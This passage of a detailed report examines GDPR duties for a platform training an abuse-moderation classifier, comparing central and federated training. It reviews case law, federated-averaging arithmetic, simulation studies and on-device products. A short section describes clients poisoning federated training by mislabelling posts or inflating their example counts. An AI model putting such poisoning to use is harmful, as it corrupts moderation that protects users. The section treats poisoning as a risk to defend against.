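Before publication, the operator must identify advertisements that contain sensitive data and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser shows that the person has explicitly consented or that another Article 9 exception applies. It must also take security measures against the unlawful copying of sensitive advertisements to other sites. The EU rules that limit intermediaries' liability for what users post do not exempt it from these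 duties.

Unlike Google in *GC and Others*, whose duty arose when someone complained, the online marketplace Russmedia had a duty to act before any complaint. An authority assessing a platform that hosts abuse about Marta could reasonably consider Russmedia the closer comparison, because the platform hosts the post, designs the system that publishes it, and decides to copy it for training.

Commentators disagree about how far the judgment reaches. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, expect it to have effects far beyond the facts of the case. Woods (2025) notes that others have questioned how far it applies to other situations. A social network handles far more posts than a marketplace handles advertisements, and asking every user to prove whom a post describes would completely change the service. It would be unwise to assume either that the same duties apply in full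 to ordinary posts or that they never will.

A duty to identify sensitive data before publication does not create an Article 9 exception for keeping copies of that data as training material. A platform might cite the judgment to argue that it needs a trained model to find such data. That argument could support a tool for detecting sensitive posts, but an abuse classifier serves a different purpose.

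### When a label accuses someone of a crime

Article 10 of the GDPR covers data "relating to criminal convictions and offences". Only an official authority may control the processing of such data, unless EU or national law authorises the processing and provides appropriate safeguards. The article has no exceptions for consent or for data that people have made public themselves. Legitimate interest is not enough without an authorising law.

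If a labeller marks a post "illegal threat" and the platform can still connect the post to an account, the platform has a record that an identifiable person appears to have committed a crime. That record may be criminal-offence data. A post saying "Marta steals from the till" may likewise be criminal-offence data about Marta, whatever label it receives. In *GC and Others*, the CJEU treated information about legal proceedings against a person as data on offences. A moderator's label is further from the criminal process, because no police officer or prosecutor has acted.

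National rules differ on how much suspicion makes data count as criminal-offence data. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018, which supplements the UK GDPR, expressly includes alleged offences, so a label could easily qualify. The Dutch Supreme Court set a higher threshold in 2009, under the previous Dutch data-protection law, requiring facts that support more than a reasonable suspicion of guilt. A hurried label might not meet that threshold, although a written threat is fairly strong evidence on its own.

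National laws authorising the use of offence data also differ. Dutch law lets an organisation process data on offences against itself or people in its service to protect its own interests. That would help with threats to the platform's moderators, but not with threats between users. The DSA's duty to deal with notices does not help either, since it does not extend to a training copy. A platform operating across the EU needs to check the law in each country whose rules apply to it, and may find none that covers the training.

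A platform can reduce the problem of criminal-offence data by labelling posts against its own rules, for example as "threatening language", and leaving criminal-law categories out of the dataset. A post can still relate to an offence whatever its label, so it helps more to remove account details, change identifying facts in the text, and never use the labels to compile a list of suspected offenders.

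### What changes when training stays on the device

Federated learning is not exempt from Article 9 or Article 10 of the GDPR, because training on a phone is still processing. Its lower risk counts in the platform's favour when the platform balances interests under Article 6, but Article 9 has no such balancing test, so a safer design alone cannot satisfy it.

Federated learning moves the mixed-dataset problem to users' phones. If one message in 100 contained sensitive data, about 95% of phones holding 300 messages would have at least one. The app could filter out sensitive messages before training without anyone at the platform seeing them. But nobody there would see the messages the filter missed either, which makes it harder to delete them or to prove that the filter works. The EDPB's draft requires the developer to show that its measures are effective.

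Consent has the same limits whether training happens on a phone or a server. Marta's sensitive data may be stored on the phones of people who gossip about her, and she cannot switch off training on those phones. The most defensible federated design would train only on what consenting adults wrote about themselves, with other people's details filtered out, but this would leave the classifier very few examples of abuse to learn from.

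## Training a moderation classifier on users' devices

Those limits would matter less if federated training could build a good classifier from the remaining examples. Researchers have tested federated moderation classifiers only in simulations, with conflicting results. With one possible exception, no platform has publicly reported training one on its users' phones, although some messaging apps run a classifier there that has already been trained.

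### One round of federated averaging

Most federated systems build on federated averaging, which McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. In each round, the aggregator sends the current model to a random group of clients. Each client may train on its labelled examples several times before returning its updated model. The aggregator then averages these models, giving more weight to clients with more examples.

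For each parameter, the new value is

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where wₖ is the value that client k sends back, nₖ is the number of examples it trained on, and n is the total for all the clients in the round.

Suppose one parameter controls how strongly the word "clown" raises a post's abuse score, and its current value is 0.50. A real classifier spreads a word's effect over many parameters, but the arithmetic is the same for each. The classifier trains on three clients, the devices of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Strangers keep calling Ana a clown, Ben belongs to a circus club, and Chloe sees a mix of posts.

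| Client | Labelled posts | Value sent back | Change | Share of the average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 100 | 0.80 | +0.30 | 10% | +0.03 |
| Ben | 300 | 0.40 | −0.10 | 30% | −0.03 |
| Chloe | 600 | 0.55 | +0.05 | 60% | +0.03 |

The contributions add up to +0.03, so the new value is 0.53. A plain average of the three would be 0.58. To apply the weights, the aggregator must also receive the number of labelled posts each client holds.

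If every client took a single training step on all its data and reported the result, the average would equal one step of central training on the pooled data. Training this way would take a huge number of rounds, and phones upload slowly and usually take part only while charging on Wi-Fi. McMahan and colleagues therefore had each client take many steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. But the clients' models then diverge before they are averaged, and the average of several good models may not be good. When the researchers averaged two digit-recognition models, the result was bad if the models had started from different random parameters, but much better than either model if they had started from the same ones. Every client therefore begins each round with the same model.

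### From a Twitter feed to a model update

Leonidou and colleagues designed their system for people who may not trust their platform to moderate. An add-on in the user's browser reads the Twitter page as it loads and picks out the relevant posts, comments or chat messages. An automatic labeller proposes a label for each, and the user adds their own. The software merges the two into a final label and stores it with the text in a database on the device.

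To train a model, the server sends the available devices a description of the task and the conditions for taking part. Each device replies with details such as the size of its dataset, its battery and its type of internet connection. The server uses these details to choose which devices will train the model, so it collects information about every device that replies, including those it doesn't choose. The chosen devices train the model on their stored posts, limit the size of the resulting updates and send them to the aggregator. The aggregator adds random noise to the sum of the updates and applies the result to the shared model.

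The clients in this design learn from the posts people read rather than the posts they write. People who receive abuse have a reason to volunteer, unlike those who write it, but almost every post in the database is then personal data about somebody else. Leonidou and colleagues point out that users may not want to share their labels either, since these reveal what kind of content a person reads or receives. They also concede that letting users define harm themselves could worsen echo chambers.

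Their design depends on an aggregator that everyone can trust, because it receives each client's update before it adds the noise. They describe its owner only as a trusted party. In practice the platform is the most likely owner, and a user who distrusts the platform would presumably not want it in that role.

### Results when every client has the same mix

Leonidou and colleagues had no access to real users' feeds, so they divided existing datasets of labelled tweets at random among simulated clients. Every client received the same number of tweets and the same share of harmful ones. The classifier was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a fairly small neural network that reads a text word by word.

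In the main comparison, each client had 100 tweets, half of them harmful, and training ran for 20 rounds. There were 50 clients where the dataset was large enough, but only 37 for the Offensive dataset and 16 for Cyberbully. The central classifier trained on the same number of tweets as all the clients combined, so the result for the main Abusive dataset comes from about 5,000 of its 86,000 tweets.

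| Dataset | Federated AUC | Central AUC | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 0.81 | 0.92 | 11 |
| Sarcastic | 0.66 | 0.75 | 9 |
| Hateful | 0.61 | 0.79 | 18 |
| Offensive | 0.78 | 0.92 | 14 |
| Cyberbully | 0.80 | 0.91 | 11 |

An AUC of 0.61 is not much better than guessing. Accuracy is a misleading measure on the Hateful dataset. Only 8% of the test tweets were harmful, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have been 92% accurate. The federated classifier was 85% accurate and the central one 79%.

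Central training on the Abusive dataset reached 0.92 with 5,000 tweets and 0.93 with 50,000, so a lack of data does not explain the federated classifier's lower score. The length of training explains some of the gap, since a run of 100 rounds without noise, with a pool of 628 clients, reached 0.85. Leonidou and colleagues also did not tune the settings separately for the four smaller datasets, so a platform that put more work into tuning could probably do somewhat better.

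The balanced clients make federated training look better than it would on real feeds. In another test, 50 clients held 1,000 tweets each. When half the tweets were harmful, the AUC was 0.83 for federated training and 0.93 for central training. When only 10% were harmful, close to the real rate on Twitter, the figures were 0.74 and 0.90. The shortage of harmful examples thus lowered the federated AUC by 0.09 and the central AUC by 0.03. A device can rebalance its data by discarding harmless posts, but if 8% of posts are harmful, its user would have to label about 625 to find the 50 harmful ones that each client had in the main comparison.

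Training appears to put little load on the device. Training on 100 tweets took about 14 seconds on a laptop with 8 GB of memory, so 20 rounds would take less than five minutes. Leonidou and colleagues did not test a phone or measure the overhead of sending the model back and forth.

### What the simulation leaves out

Machine-learning researchers call data that differ from client to client "non-IID" (not independent and identically distributed). Leonidou and colleagues use the term for their test with 10% harmful tweets, but every client in that test had the same 10%, so it measured the effect of having few harmful examples, not of differences between clients. Real feeds vary widely. Someone targeted by a harassment campaign may have hundreds of abusive replies, while most people have almost none. Updates from their phones then change the model in opposite directions, and the averaged model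 may suit neither group.

Labels are a harder problem. McMahan and colleagues considered federated learning ideal for tasks where labels follow from what people do with their phones. Next-word prediction fits this description because the user goes on to type the correct word. But someone who reads an insult and scrolls past it provides no label. A platform could label content with software, but if that software already recognises abuse, the new classifier would have little to learn. It could also ask users to label content, but few would keep doing so.

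Training may not need many volunteers. Cutting the clients from 50 to 10, with 1,000 tweets each, lowered the AUC only from 0.83 to 0.81. If one in a thousand of the example platform's users took part, it would have 1,000 clients. But the volunteers would not be typical users, and the platform could not check their labels without seeing the posts. Paid crowdworkers labelled the main dataset in Leonidou and colleagues' experiments, so the results don't measure how well users would label posts.

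The simulated clients also never dropped out. Real phones go offline, and the ones that remain are not a random sample. McMahan and colleagues give the example of American and British English speakers, who plug in their phones at different times. In the EU, a training round that starts at 23:00 in Lisbon starts at 01:00 in Helsinki, so more Finnish phones than Portuguese ones are likely to be charging. The classifier could then learn more about abuse in Finnish than in Portuguese.

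Finally, clients can poison the training, and users have a motive to do so when the classifier will judge their own posts for abuse. A client can label insults as harmless or lie about how many examples it has. If Ana's phone claimed 9,100 labelled posts instead of 100, the "clown" parameter would rise to 0.77 instead of 0.53. The aggregator can cap the count, but it cannot read the posts to check the labels, as a reviewer could with a central dataset. Leonidou and colleagues list poisoning as unresolved, along with bias and why users would take part.

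*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) examines the same threat for language models. It simulates training in which 20% to 50% of the clients are malicious, and presents a filter that tries to identify them from their updates. Such a filter has to inspect each client's update separately, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. A platform may therefore have to choose between checking each client's update for attacks and hiding those updates from itself.

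### The preprint and the published paper

The 2022 preprint by Leonidou and colleagues and the 2023 published version contain the same results table, but their text differs. The preprint gives the total number of training tweets in the main test as 100,000. The published version gives 50,000, which matches 50 clients with 1,000 tweets each. Only the published version includes the argument about giving users control, the warning about echo chambers and the list of open problems.

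The published conclusion also drops the preprint's claim that the framework complies with the GDPR, but an ethics statement after it says that the suggested methodology "complies with the GDPR and ePrivacy regulations". The ethics statement then explains that the researchers reused datasets that others had published, removed usernames and ran everything on their own machines. These are sensible precautions for an experiment, but they do not affect whether a browser add-on may read and store other people's posts.

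A second paper by the same four authors, *Privacy-Preserving Online Content Moderation with Federated Learning*, appeared on the same day in 2023. Its abstract reports the same results, so it does not independently confirm them.

### Studies with larger models and different clients

Gala, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) reached the opposite result in *A Federated Approach for Hate Speech Detection*. They merged eight public datasets into 293,300 posts, split the training portion evenly among 100 simulated clients (about 2,000 posts each) and trained five kinds of model for 300 rounds. For every kind of model, the best federated version had a higher F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than the centrally trained one. RoBERTa, a language model already trained on a large body of general text, scored 72.6 with federated training and 71.0 with central training. Logistic regression, a much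 simpler method, gained nearly seven points from federated training.

Part of that advantage probably comes from how the study made the comparison. Each federated figure is the best of 18 runs with different settings, while each central figure is a single baseline. When clients made only one pass over their data per round, federated RoBERTa never scored above 67.8. Even so, the study suggests that the gap Leonidou and colleagues found is not inevitable. One of its five models, a recurrent network similar to their GRU, scored slightly higher with federated training (69.2) than with central training (67.9). The most obvious difference between the two studies is that this one trained for 300 rounds and theirs for 20.

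Gala and colleagues defended the even spread of data by citing a survey in which 40% of US social media users had experienced online harassment. But users' feeds can differ even if harassment is common. Federated averaging is easier when data is evenly spread, and *FeDeRA* (2024) notes that accuracy falls noticeably when clients' data differ. It cites research in which starting from a pretrained language model, instead of from random parameters, reduces this loss of accuracy.

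*A Federated Approach to Few-Shot Hate Speech Detection for Marginalized Communities* (Ye, Wisiorek and colleagues, 2024) has the most realistic differences between clients of any of the studies, but is also the smallest. It simulated four clients, each with hate speech against one group in one language: Black people and LGBTQ people in Afrikaans, and LGBTQ people and Ukrainian war victims in Russian. It adapted two pretrained multilingual models with at most 15 sentences per client over five rounds, and compared the result with training each client alone.

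The paper describes the improvement from federated training as consistent, but its figures are more mixed. With nine sentences per client, F1 rose for every group, by 0.01 to 0.06. With 15 sentences, the larger model's F1 rose for all four groups, by up to 0.15, while the smaller model's fell for three of them, by up to 0.11. Keeping each client's last layers on its device, so that they adapt to its own group, helped some groups and hurt others. In one case, F1 rose by 0.06 for one group and fell by 0.14 for another.

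Ye and colleagues also ran the same test sentences through Perspective API, a widely used central tool for scoring toxic text. In Russian it scored 0.75 and 0.81, higher than every federated model trained on 15 sentences. In Afrikaans, which the tool does not support, the federated models scored higher. Under the necessity condition for legitimate interest, these results weaken the case for training on users' phones in Russian and strengthen it for languages that the available tools handle badly. The platform would also have to test current general-purpose models, because they cover far more languages than Perspective did.

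Zampieri, Premasiri and Ranasinghe (2024) simulated federated learning between organisations in *A Federated Learning Approach to Privacy Preserving Offensive Language Identification*, treating four public datasets as if four organisations held them. They trained a model on each dataset, averaged the models once and then trained the average a little more on one of the datasets. The averaged model beat a system in which four separate models voted, but on all four datasets the best model was one trained only on that dataset. On the AHSD dataset, for example, that model had an F1 of 0.931, against 0.921 for the averaged model. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that the method beats the baselines on every dataset.

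Averaging helped on a second dataset, OLID, where a model averaged from ones trained on each dataset scored 0.836, while a model trained only on AHSD fell to 0.743. Small platforms could use this method to learn from one another without exchanging posts. But each organisation still gathers its own training set centrally, so the method does not keep users' posts from their own platform, and the study does not support the case for training on phones.

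The most useful finding for labelling comes from *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (de Souza Bueno Júnior, Ye and colleagues, 2025). The experiment used Afrikaans and Russian sentences, eight clients with 50 sentences each, and ten rounds. Without added noise, a small pretrained model scored an F1 of 0.74 when half of each client's sentences were hateful. When it was trained only on hateful sentences, to imitate a system that learns only from user reports, F1 fell to 0.40, below the 0.43 it scored with no training on the task. The 0.40 score is almost exactly that of a classifier that calls every sentence hateful, which is what a model would be expected to learn from examples of only one kind.

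A classifier trained only on reported messages would therefore perform poorly. A phone could label every unreported message harmless, but that would mislabel any abuse its user didn't report, and the platform would again be processing ordinary private messages.

All these models are small by current standards because a phone has to store and train them. Even in simulation, de Souza Bueno Júnior and colleagues had to drop two larger models when communication between the server and eight clients timed out. A platform that trains its classifier centrally avoids these limits.

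### Whether any platform does this

Many products that promise private, on-device protection use on-device filtering, in which a company trains a classifier elsewhere and sends the finished model to the phone to score messages. This is not federated learning, because the phone does not train the model or send back model updates.

In August, for example, Meta (2026) previewed Scam Alert, an optional WhatsApp feature that warns users about likely scam messages without sending message content off the device for classification. InfoQ (2026) reports that the feature builds on PAPAYA, Meta's system for federated analytics. Federated analytics collects statistics from many devices, such as how often something happens, without gathering the underlying data, and does not train a model.

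Google Messages comes closer, because it uses both on-device scam detection and federated learning, though for different features. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* describes a model on the phone that looks for suspicious patterns in conversations. To improve its models, Google uses messages it receives on its servers, and it told The Stack that these are only messages users have flagged as scams. Google uses federated learning for Smart Reply and other writing suggestions. Phones send summaries of model changes, and a secure aggregation protocol combines summaries from thousands of devices so that Google cannot inspect any single one. The setting is on unless the user turns it off.

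| Feature | What happens on the phone | What leaves the phone | Federated training for moderation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp Scam Alert | A finished model scores messages | No message content for classification | No |
| Google Messages Scam Detection | A finished model scores messages | Messages that users flag as scams | No, Google trains on its servers |
| Google Messages Smart Reply | The model trains on the user's messages and interactions | Model updates, under secure aggregation | No, it trains writing suggestions |
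| Snap's phishing model | The model trains on data about links | The updated model | Possibly, in a different form |

Google's example shows that federated training on private messages is technically possible at scale. Google runs this system in the same app as its scam filter, but it improves the filter with messages that users choose to send in. One likely reason is that a flagged message arrives with a label that Google can check.

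The possible exception is a model that detects links to fake login pages, described in Snap's *Device-Distributed Machine Learning*. Snap's method passes one model from device to device instead of averaging many updates, and each device adjusts the model using data that stay on the device. Snap presents the phishing model as a practical example of the method but does not report that it protects users today. Phishing also suits this kind of training better than abuse does, because whether a link leads to a fake login page is a factual question, while people disagree about what counts as an insult.

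In *Federate Phishing Detection*, Mozilla.ai proposes a similar approach for web browsing, which would train a link classifier on the addresses people click without collecting their browsing histories. Mozilla.ai released it as a launch partner of Flower Hub, which aims to move federated learning from research into real applications.

Slow development may explain why platforms have held back. Meta (2022) built a federated system that could train and deploy production models, but reported that developing a model this way was several orders of magnitude slower than doing it centrally. Better tools may have narrowed the gap since then. Slow development is a particular problem for an abuse classifier, because the platform has to retrain it whenever abusers change their vocabulary.

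## Comparing central and federated training, duty by duty

If the platform in the example could build a federated system that keeps up with abusers' changing vocabulary, it would still owe the same GDPR duties as a platform that trains centrally, because training on a phone is still processing. Some of those duties would be easier to meet and others harder.

The most detailed official comparison is *TechDispatch on Federated Learning*, which the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish data-protection authority jointly published in June 2025. It lists five benefits over central training and four challenges, and states that it is not a policy position of the Supervisor. Its examples include hospitals, cars and voice assistants, so some of its points do not apply to moderating a feed of other people's posts.

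### Who answers for training on a phone

The platform is the controller under both designs. According to *Determining the legal qualification of AI system providers*, guidance from the French data-protection authority (CNIL), the means that a controller decides on include which data to use, about whom, for how long, and on what hardware and software. In one of the guidance's examples, a video-streaming platform that reuses its customers' data to train a recommendation system is the controller of that new processing. A platform that runs federated training makes the same choices. It writes the training code and decides which posts count and when training stops, while the phone's owner decides, at most, whether to take part.

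In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (C-210/16, June 2018), the CJEU rejected a defence similar to one the platform might raise, that it never sees the posts. The Court held a German education company jointly responsible with Facebook for the data of visitors to its Facebook fan page, even though the company received only anonymous statistics about them. As EU Law Analysis (2018) reports, the Court said that joint responsibility does not require each party to have access to the data.

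A month later, in *Jehovah's Witnesses* (C-25/17), the CJEU considered notes that members of the religious community took about people they visited door to door. In the passage that the law firm Morgan Lewis (2018) quotes, the court said that anyone who influences processing for their own purposes, and so helps to determine its purposes and means, may be a controller, even without giving written instructions. Both judgments applied the directive that the GDPR replaced, but its definition of a controller was almost the same. The case for treating the platform as a controller is stronger than in either judgment, because the platform designs the processing itself.

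An outside company that runs the aggregator on the platform's instructions is normally a processor. The Norwegian Data Protection Authority's *Finterai* similarly concluded that a start-up that wanted to help banks detect money laundering through federated learning was probably their processor, and that the banks were the controllers. If the platform's contractor kept the updates to improve its own products, it would become a controller for that use.

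Responsibility is more complicated when several platforms train a classifier together. Dastra, a privacy-software vendor, reports the French authority's view that developers who use the same federated protocol can become joint controllers if they jointly decide the purpose and means of processing. In an autumn 2022 pilot, the Swedish authority, IMY, concluded that two healthcare providers would disclose personal data to each other by combining models they had trained separately. It warned against applying that conclusion to other forms of federated learning. Jacquemin (2026), in *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*, argues that decentralising data does not decentralise controllership, and that federated systems spread governance duties over several parties. Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to agree who does what, and in Opinion 28/2024 the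 EDPB expects developers to settle their roles before processing begins.

### The household exemption and other people's posts

The platform cannot use the exemption for personal and household activities in Article 2(2)(c) of the GDPR, because it is a company. It also cannot rely on its users' exemption, since Recital 18 says that the GDPR applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal or household processing.

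Whether the household exemption covers the user is less clear. Reading and deleting messages is a household activity, but helping to train a classifier that will moderate a million other people's messages is hard to call purely personal. In *Jehovah's Witnesses*, the CJEU refused to apply the exemption to notes that members took while preaching door to door, because the preaching extended beyond their private lives.

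Losing the exemption matters only if the user is also a controller. The Court said in *Wirtschaftsakademie* that merely using a social network does not make someone jointly responsible for the network's processing. A user who only switches training on is in much the same position. A volunteer in Leonidou and colleagues' system has more influence, because volunteers label posts according to their own idea of harm. The platform can reduce the risk that volunteers become controllers by fixing the categories and selecting the posts itself.

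The larger problem is that a phone that shows a social feed holds mostly what other people wrote. If Ana's phone trains on 100 posts by 70 other authors, her consent doesn't cover those authors or anyone they mention. The joint report says that keeping training data on a personal device simplifies consent, but it assumes that the device holds only data its own user generated. That assumption is true of a smartwatch that records its wearer's pulse.

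Bürgler, in *Federated Learning*, favours the technology but accepts that someone who holds other people's data may take part only if the processing is lawful. The platform therefore needs a legal basis for processing the 70 authors' data as well as Ana's, usually legitimate interest, which requires the same three-step test as central training. Separate rules on reading data from a device may also require Ana's consent.

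### The two designs side by side

The table shows how the platform's duties change if it trains on phones instead of on its own servers.

| Duty | What improves | What stays the same | What gets harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimisation | No central training copy, and no staff reading it | The platform must justify the posts it uses | Reaching the same accuracy may take more posts |
| Storage limitation | No central training set to forget | Every copy needs a deletion date | Deleting copies from phones that are offline |
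| Security | No single store holds all the training data | The platform must still protect the posts it hosts | Protecting devices that the platform does not own |
| Transparency | The app can show users which posts it used | Users and people like Marta are owed information | Explaining training on other people's phones |
| Accuracy and data quality | Phones may hold more recent posts | The platform answers for wrong labels | Finding errors, duplicates and bias |
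| Data protection by design | The design limits access from the start | Measures have to work in practice | Correcting mistakes in code on users' phones |
| DPIA | Proportionality is easier to argue | The platform almost certainly needs one | There are more kinds of attack to assess |
| Transfers outside the EU | Labellers abroad no longer read the posts | The rules cover any personal data sent abroad | Deciding whether model updates count |

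### Minimisation and storage limitation

Experts are most positive about federated learning on data minimisation and storage limitation. Lieftink, Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of federated learning for public health purposes*, interviewed seven specialists in federated learning and seven in the GDPR, then discussed the findings with a panel of five of them. The experts agreed that federated learning preserves minimisation better than traditional methods, because the central server sees only what it needs to update the model. They also agreed that it supports storage limitation, because it doesn't require another store of data.

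The interviews took place in April and May 2021 and concerned public-health bodies. Six of the seven specialists in each group had no experience in the other group's field. The study is a useful record of informed opinion, but it did not examine an actual system or its compliance.

Minimisation covers both how many people can see the data and how much data the platform uses. Federated learning clearly reduces the first, but the joint report notes in a footnote that it does not affect how much training data devices use locally. For a moderation classifier, that amount may even rise. In the experiments by Leonidou and colleagues, central training on 5,000 tweets gave a better classifier than federated training on 50,000.

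Finding harmful examples adds to the total processing. If each volunteer must review about 625 posts to find 50 harmful ones, 1,000 volunteers would review 625,000. A central team could take many of its harmful examples from posts that users have already reported. For public posts, a federated design could therefore involve far more processing than a central one, though each device would handle only a small part.

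The federated system also generates data that central training does not need, such as each phone's battery level, connection type and number of labelled posts. In the *Finterai* project, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority raised a related concern that banks might collect customer data merely to take part, because a federated system needs participants to hold similar data. It advised designing the system so that banks could wait to obtain personal data until they knew they would use it. A moderation app would raise the same concern if it downloaded extra posts in case a training round needed them, so it should train only on content it has already fetched for the user to read.

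Federated learning helps with storage limitation because it removes the central training copy, the kind of leftover copy that caused the breach in *Digi*. Zuziak and Rinzivillo, in *Federated Learning as an Analytical Framework for Personal Data Management*, argue that a storage limit is almost impossible to guarantee once raw data leave a device. Their paper proposes an experiment and reports no results, but the reasoning holds when a phone trains on data it would store anyway.

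The reasoning fails if the training software builds its own database of posts, as the browser add-on by Leonidou and colleagues does. When an author deletes a post, the platform can delete the central training copy in one operation if it has kept the post's identifier. With local databases, it has to send a deletion instruction to every phone that might hold the post, and phones that are switched off will receive it late. A local database should therefore delete posts automatically after a short period, even if the phone cannot reach the server.

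Bürgler and several of the experts whom Lieftink and colleagues interviewed also see an advantage for purpose limitation, because federated training creates no central dataset that could be reused. However, the platform can reuse the system that sends training tasks to phones. It could train an abuse classifier one month and an advertising model on the same messages the next. To prevent that, it would have to restrict which tasks the app accepts and record every task it sends.

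### Security and the size of a breach

Removing the central store changes the size of a breach. Suppose 1,000 phones each hold 100 training posts, and each phone has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, ten phones would be compromised each year, exposing 1,000 posts. A central store of all 100,000 posts with the same 1% risk would also expose 1,000 posts a year on average, but through a single breach of every post about once a century. With the phones, small breaches would happen nearly every year and large ones almost never.

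In practice the risks would not be equal. A company can hire security staff to protect its server, while the joint report says that owners of personal devices generally lack organisations' expertise and resources. A thief who steals a phone will probably be more interested in its owner's messages than in its training data. Still, labels stored beside the posts would show which messages the owner considered abusive, so the app should encrypt the labels.

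For public posts, the platform's main database remains a bigger target than the training copy. An attacker who breaks into it gets the posts whether or not a training copy exists, although central training also exposes the labels, the contractor's systems and the labellers' accounts to attack. Federated training improves security most for messages that the platform cannot otherwise read.

Updates in federated learning still travel from the phones to the aggregator, so Bürgler overstates the benefit in writing that it eliminates several weaknesses of central training, including interception during data transfers. The joint report warns that attackers could analyse local models on the device, in transit or on arrival, and that these models are more likely than the shared one to reveal information about their training data. Whoever controls the aggregator or the app's update system could also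 send harmful code to every participating phone.

A platform may also find breaches harder to notice with federated training. Article 33 requires a controller to notify the supervisory authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The platform would notice an intruder on its own servers sooner than malware on one user's phone, so it needs a way for users to report lost or infected devices.

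### Transparency

The platform must tell people what it does with their data, wherever the training takes place. Article 13 of the GDPR applies when the platform collects data from the person concerned, and Article 14 when it obtains them elsewhere. Marta falls under Article 14 because her neighbours wrote the posts about her. Article 14 does not require a platform to inform people individually if that would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB says AI developers may rely on this exemption only if they fully meet its conditions.

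An app that trains on the phone could list the posts used in last night's training round and show when it sent the model update, information that a server-side system rarely offers. Zuziak and Rinzivillo recommend telling users how training works and what data it uses on their devices, and letting them withdraw at any time. They also warn against shifting the work of data protection onto users, as a screen full of settings would do.

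Authors gain much less from federated training. Ben may know that the platform trains a classifier without realising that strangers' phones are training it on his posts. He cannot see which phones used a particular post, and the platform may not know either. The notice to all users therefore has to state plainly that other people's devices may train on what they write. Bürgler argues that federated learning makes data easier to trace to its source and so supports the right of access, but this argument fits a hospital with its own patient records better than posts spread across thousands of feeds.

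The joint report says that controllers should also tell people about the remaining risk that someone might reconstruct personal data from updates or models. A notice saying "Your data never leaves your phone" would be misleading unless the platform had shown that the updates contain no personal data.

### Accuracy, data quality and bias

"Accuracy" can mean that personal data is correct, as the GDPR requires, or that a dataset is good enough to train on. The joint report separates the two. A label that wrongly marks a user's post as abusive is a problem for that user even if the finished classifier works well. Federated learning makes both kinds of accuracy harder to check.

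A central team can have two people label the same post, investigate disagreements and examine a sample from each language. It can also find duplicates. If an insulting joke appears in the feeds of 400 of the 1,000 volunteers, the team can keep one copy. In federated training, 400 phones may train on it separately, and if their common label is wrong, the mistake enters the training 400 times. No phone can detect the repetition alone, and the server has no access to the posts.

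The joint report describes partial remedies. The server can ask phones for statistics about their data, or use private set intersection, a cryptographic method that finds items common to several datasets without exchanging the datasets. It can also add one client's update to the shared model and check whether performance improves. Researchers have measured how far training moves each local model, but they disagree about what a large movement indicates when clients' data differ.

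The platform would still need a central test set, because testing whether an update improves the model requires posts with reliable labels. Measuring the classifier's recall to within about three percentage points would require around 1,100 abusive posts. If 8% of posts are abusive, a representative test set would contain more than 13,000 posts. That is far fewer than the 86,000 that Leonidou and colleagues had, but the test set is still a central collection of personal data and needs its own legal basis and deletion date.

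Bias is hard to find for the same reason. One federated-learning specialist told Lieftink and colleagues that training could under-represent some groups or overlook them. A moderation classifier might, for example, flag ordinary posts in a minority dialect because few of its speakers took part in training. Bürgler describes two methods that could help. One minimises the error for the worst-served group instead of the average error, but it does not correct bias in the labels. The other calculates performance for each group without exposing individuals, but it requires data on who belongs to which group, and for ethnicity that is special-category data.

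Some of the experts thought that federated learning could improve accuracy, because data at their source are more likely to be current. This makes sense for a hospital that updates its own records, but a volunteer's phone may hold a post that its author has since corrected or deleted.

### Data protection by design

Article 25 of the GDPR requires controllers to build data protection into their systems, taking account of the state of the art, cost, the nature and purposes of the processing, and the risks to people. It also requires controllers to process, by default, only the data each purpose needs. It prescribes no particular technology, so federated learning is not required and does not guarantee compliance.

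Bürgler calls federated learning "data protection by design" in action. Recital 69 of the EU's AI Act offers some support for this, as it mentions technology that brings algorithms to the data as one way to protect personal data during training. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, is more cautious in its guest post for the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, *Data protection considerations for implementing federated learning* (2024). It says federated learning can help demonstrate data protection by design, but organisations should combine it with other privacy techniques if their assessment shows that updates could expose identifiable information.

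The ICO's approach fits Article 25 better, because the article requires measures that work in the particular system. A federated platform might train on every message by default, keep each phone's update indefinitely and call the system private because no raw text leaves the device. A central team that takes a small sample of public posts, removes names and account details, restricts access and deletes the sample after training would have a better claim to data protection by design.

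Mistakes also take longer to correct in a federated design. If a filter in the central pipeline lets health data through, an engineer can fix it that afternoon. If the filter runs inside the app, the platform has to publish an update and wait for people to install it, so it should be able to stop all training remotely in the meantime.

### Transfers outside the EU

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). A transfer needs a legal basis, such as a European Commission decision that the country protects data adequately, or standard contractual clauses between the sender and the recipient. Storing a central training set in a US data centre can be a transfer, and so can letting a contractor's staff outside the EEA read posts on servers in Europe, even if they download nothing.

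Federated training removes the labellers' access to posts, but an aggregator in the United States would still receive model updates from European phones. If the updates are personal data, the platform needs to check whether Chapter V applies. The joint report lists reduced "transfer" as a benefit, but there the word refers to sharing less data between parties, so the report doesn't settle whether Chapter V applies.

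The transfer rules are unclear when an app sends data from a user to a company abroad. Under the EDPB's 2023 guidelines, a transfer involves one controller or processor disclosing data to another, so data that people send directly on their own initiative do not count. But the platform's code sends model updates from the phone. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million over drivers' data that reached its US servers through the app, and rejected the argument that no transfer had taken place. The simplest solution is to keep the aggregator and its operators in the EU, although a platform could do the same with a central training set.

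### Whether central collection is still necessary

Legitimate interest is a legal basis only for necessary processing. Critics of central training could argue that if federated learning can train the classifier on phones, collecting a central dataset is unnecessary and the platform loses that legal basis.

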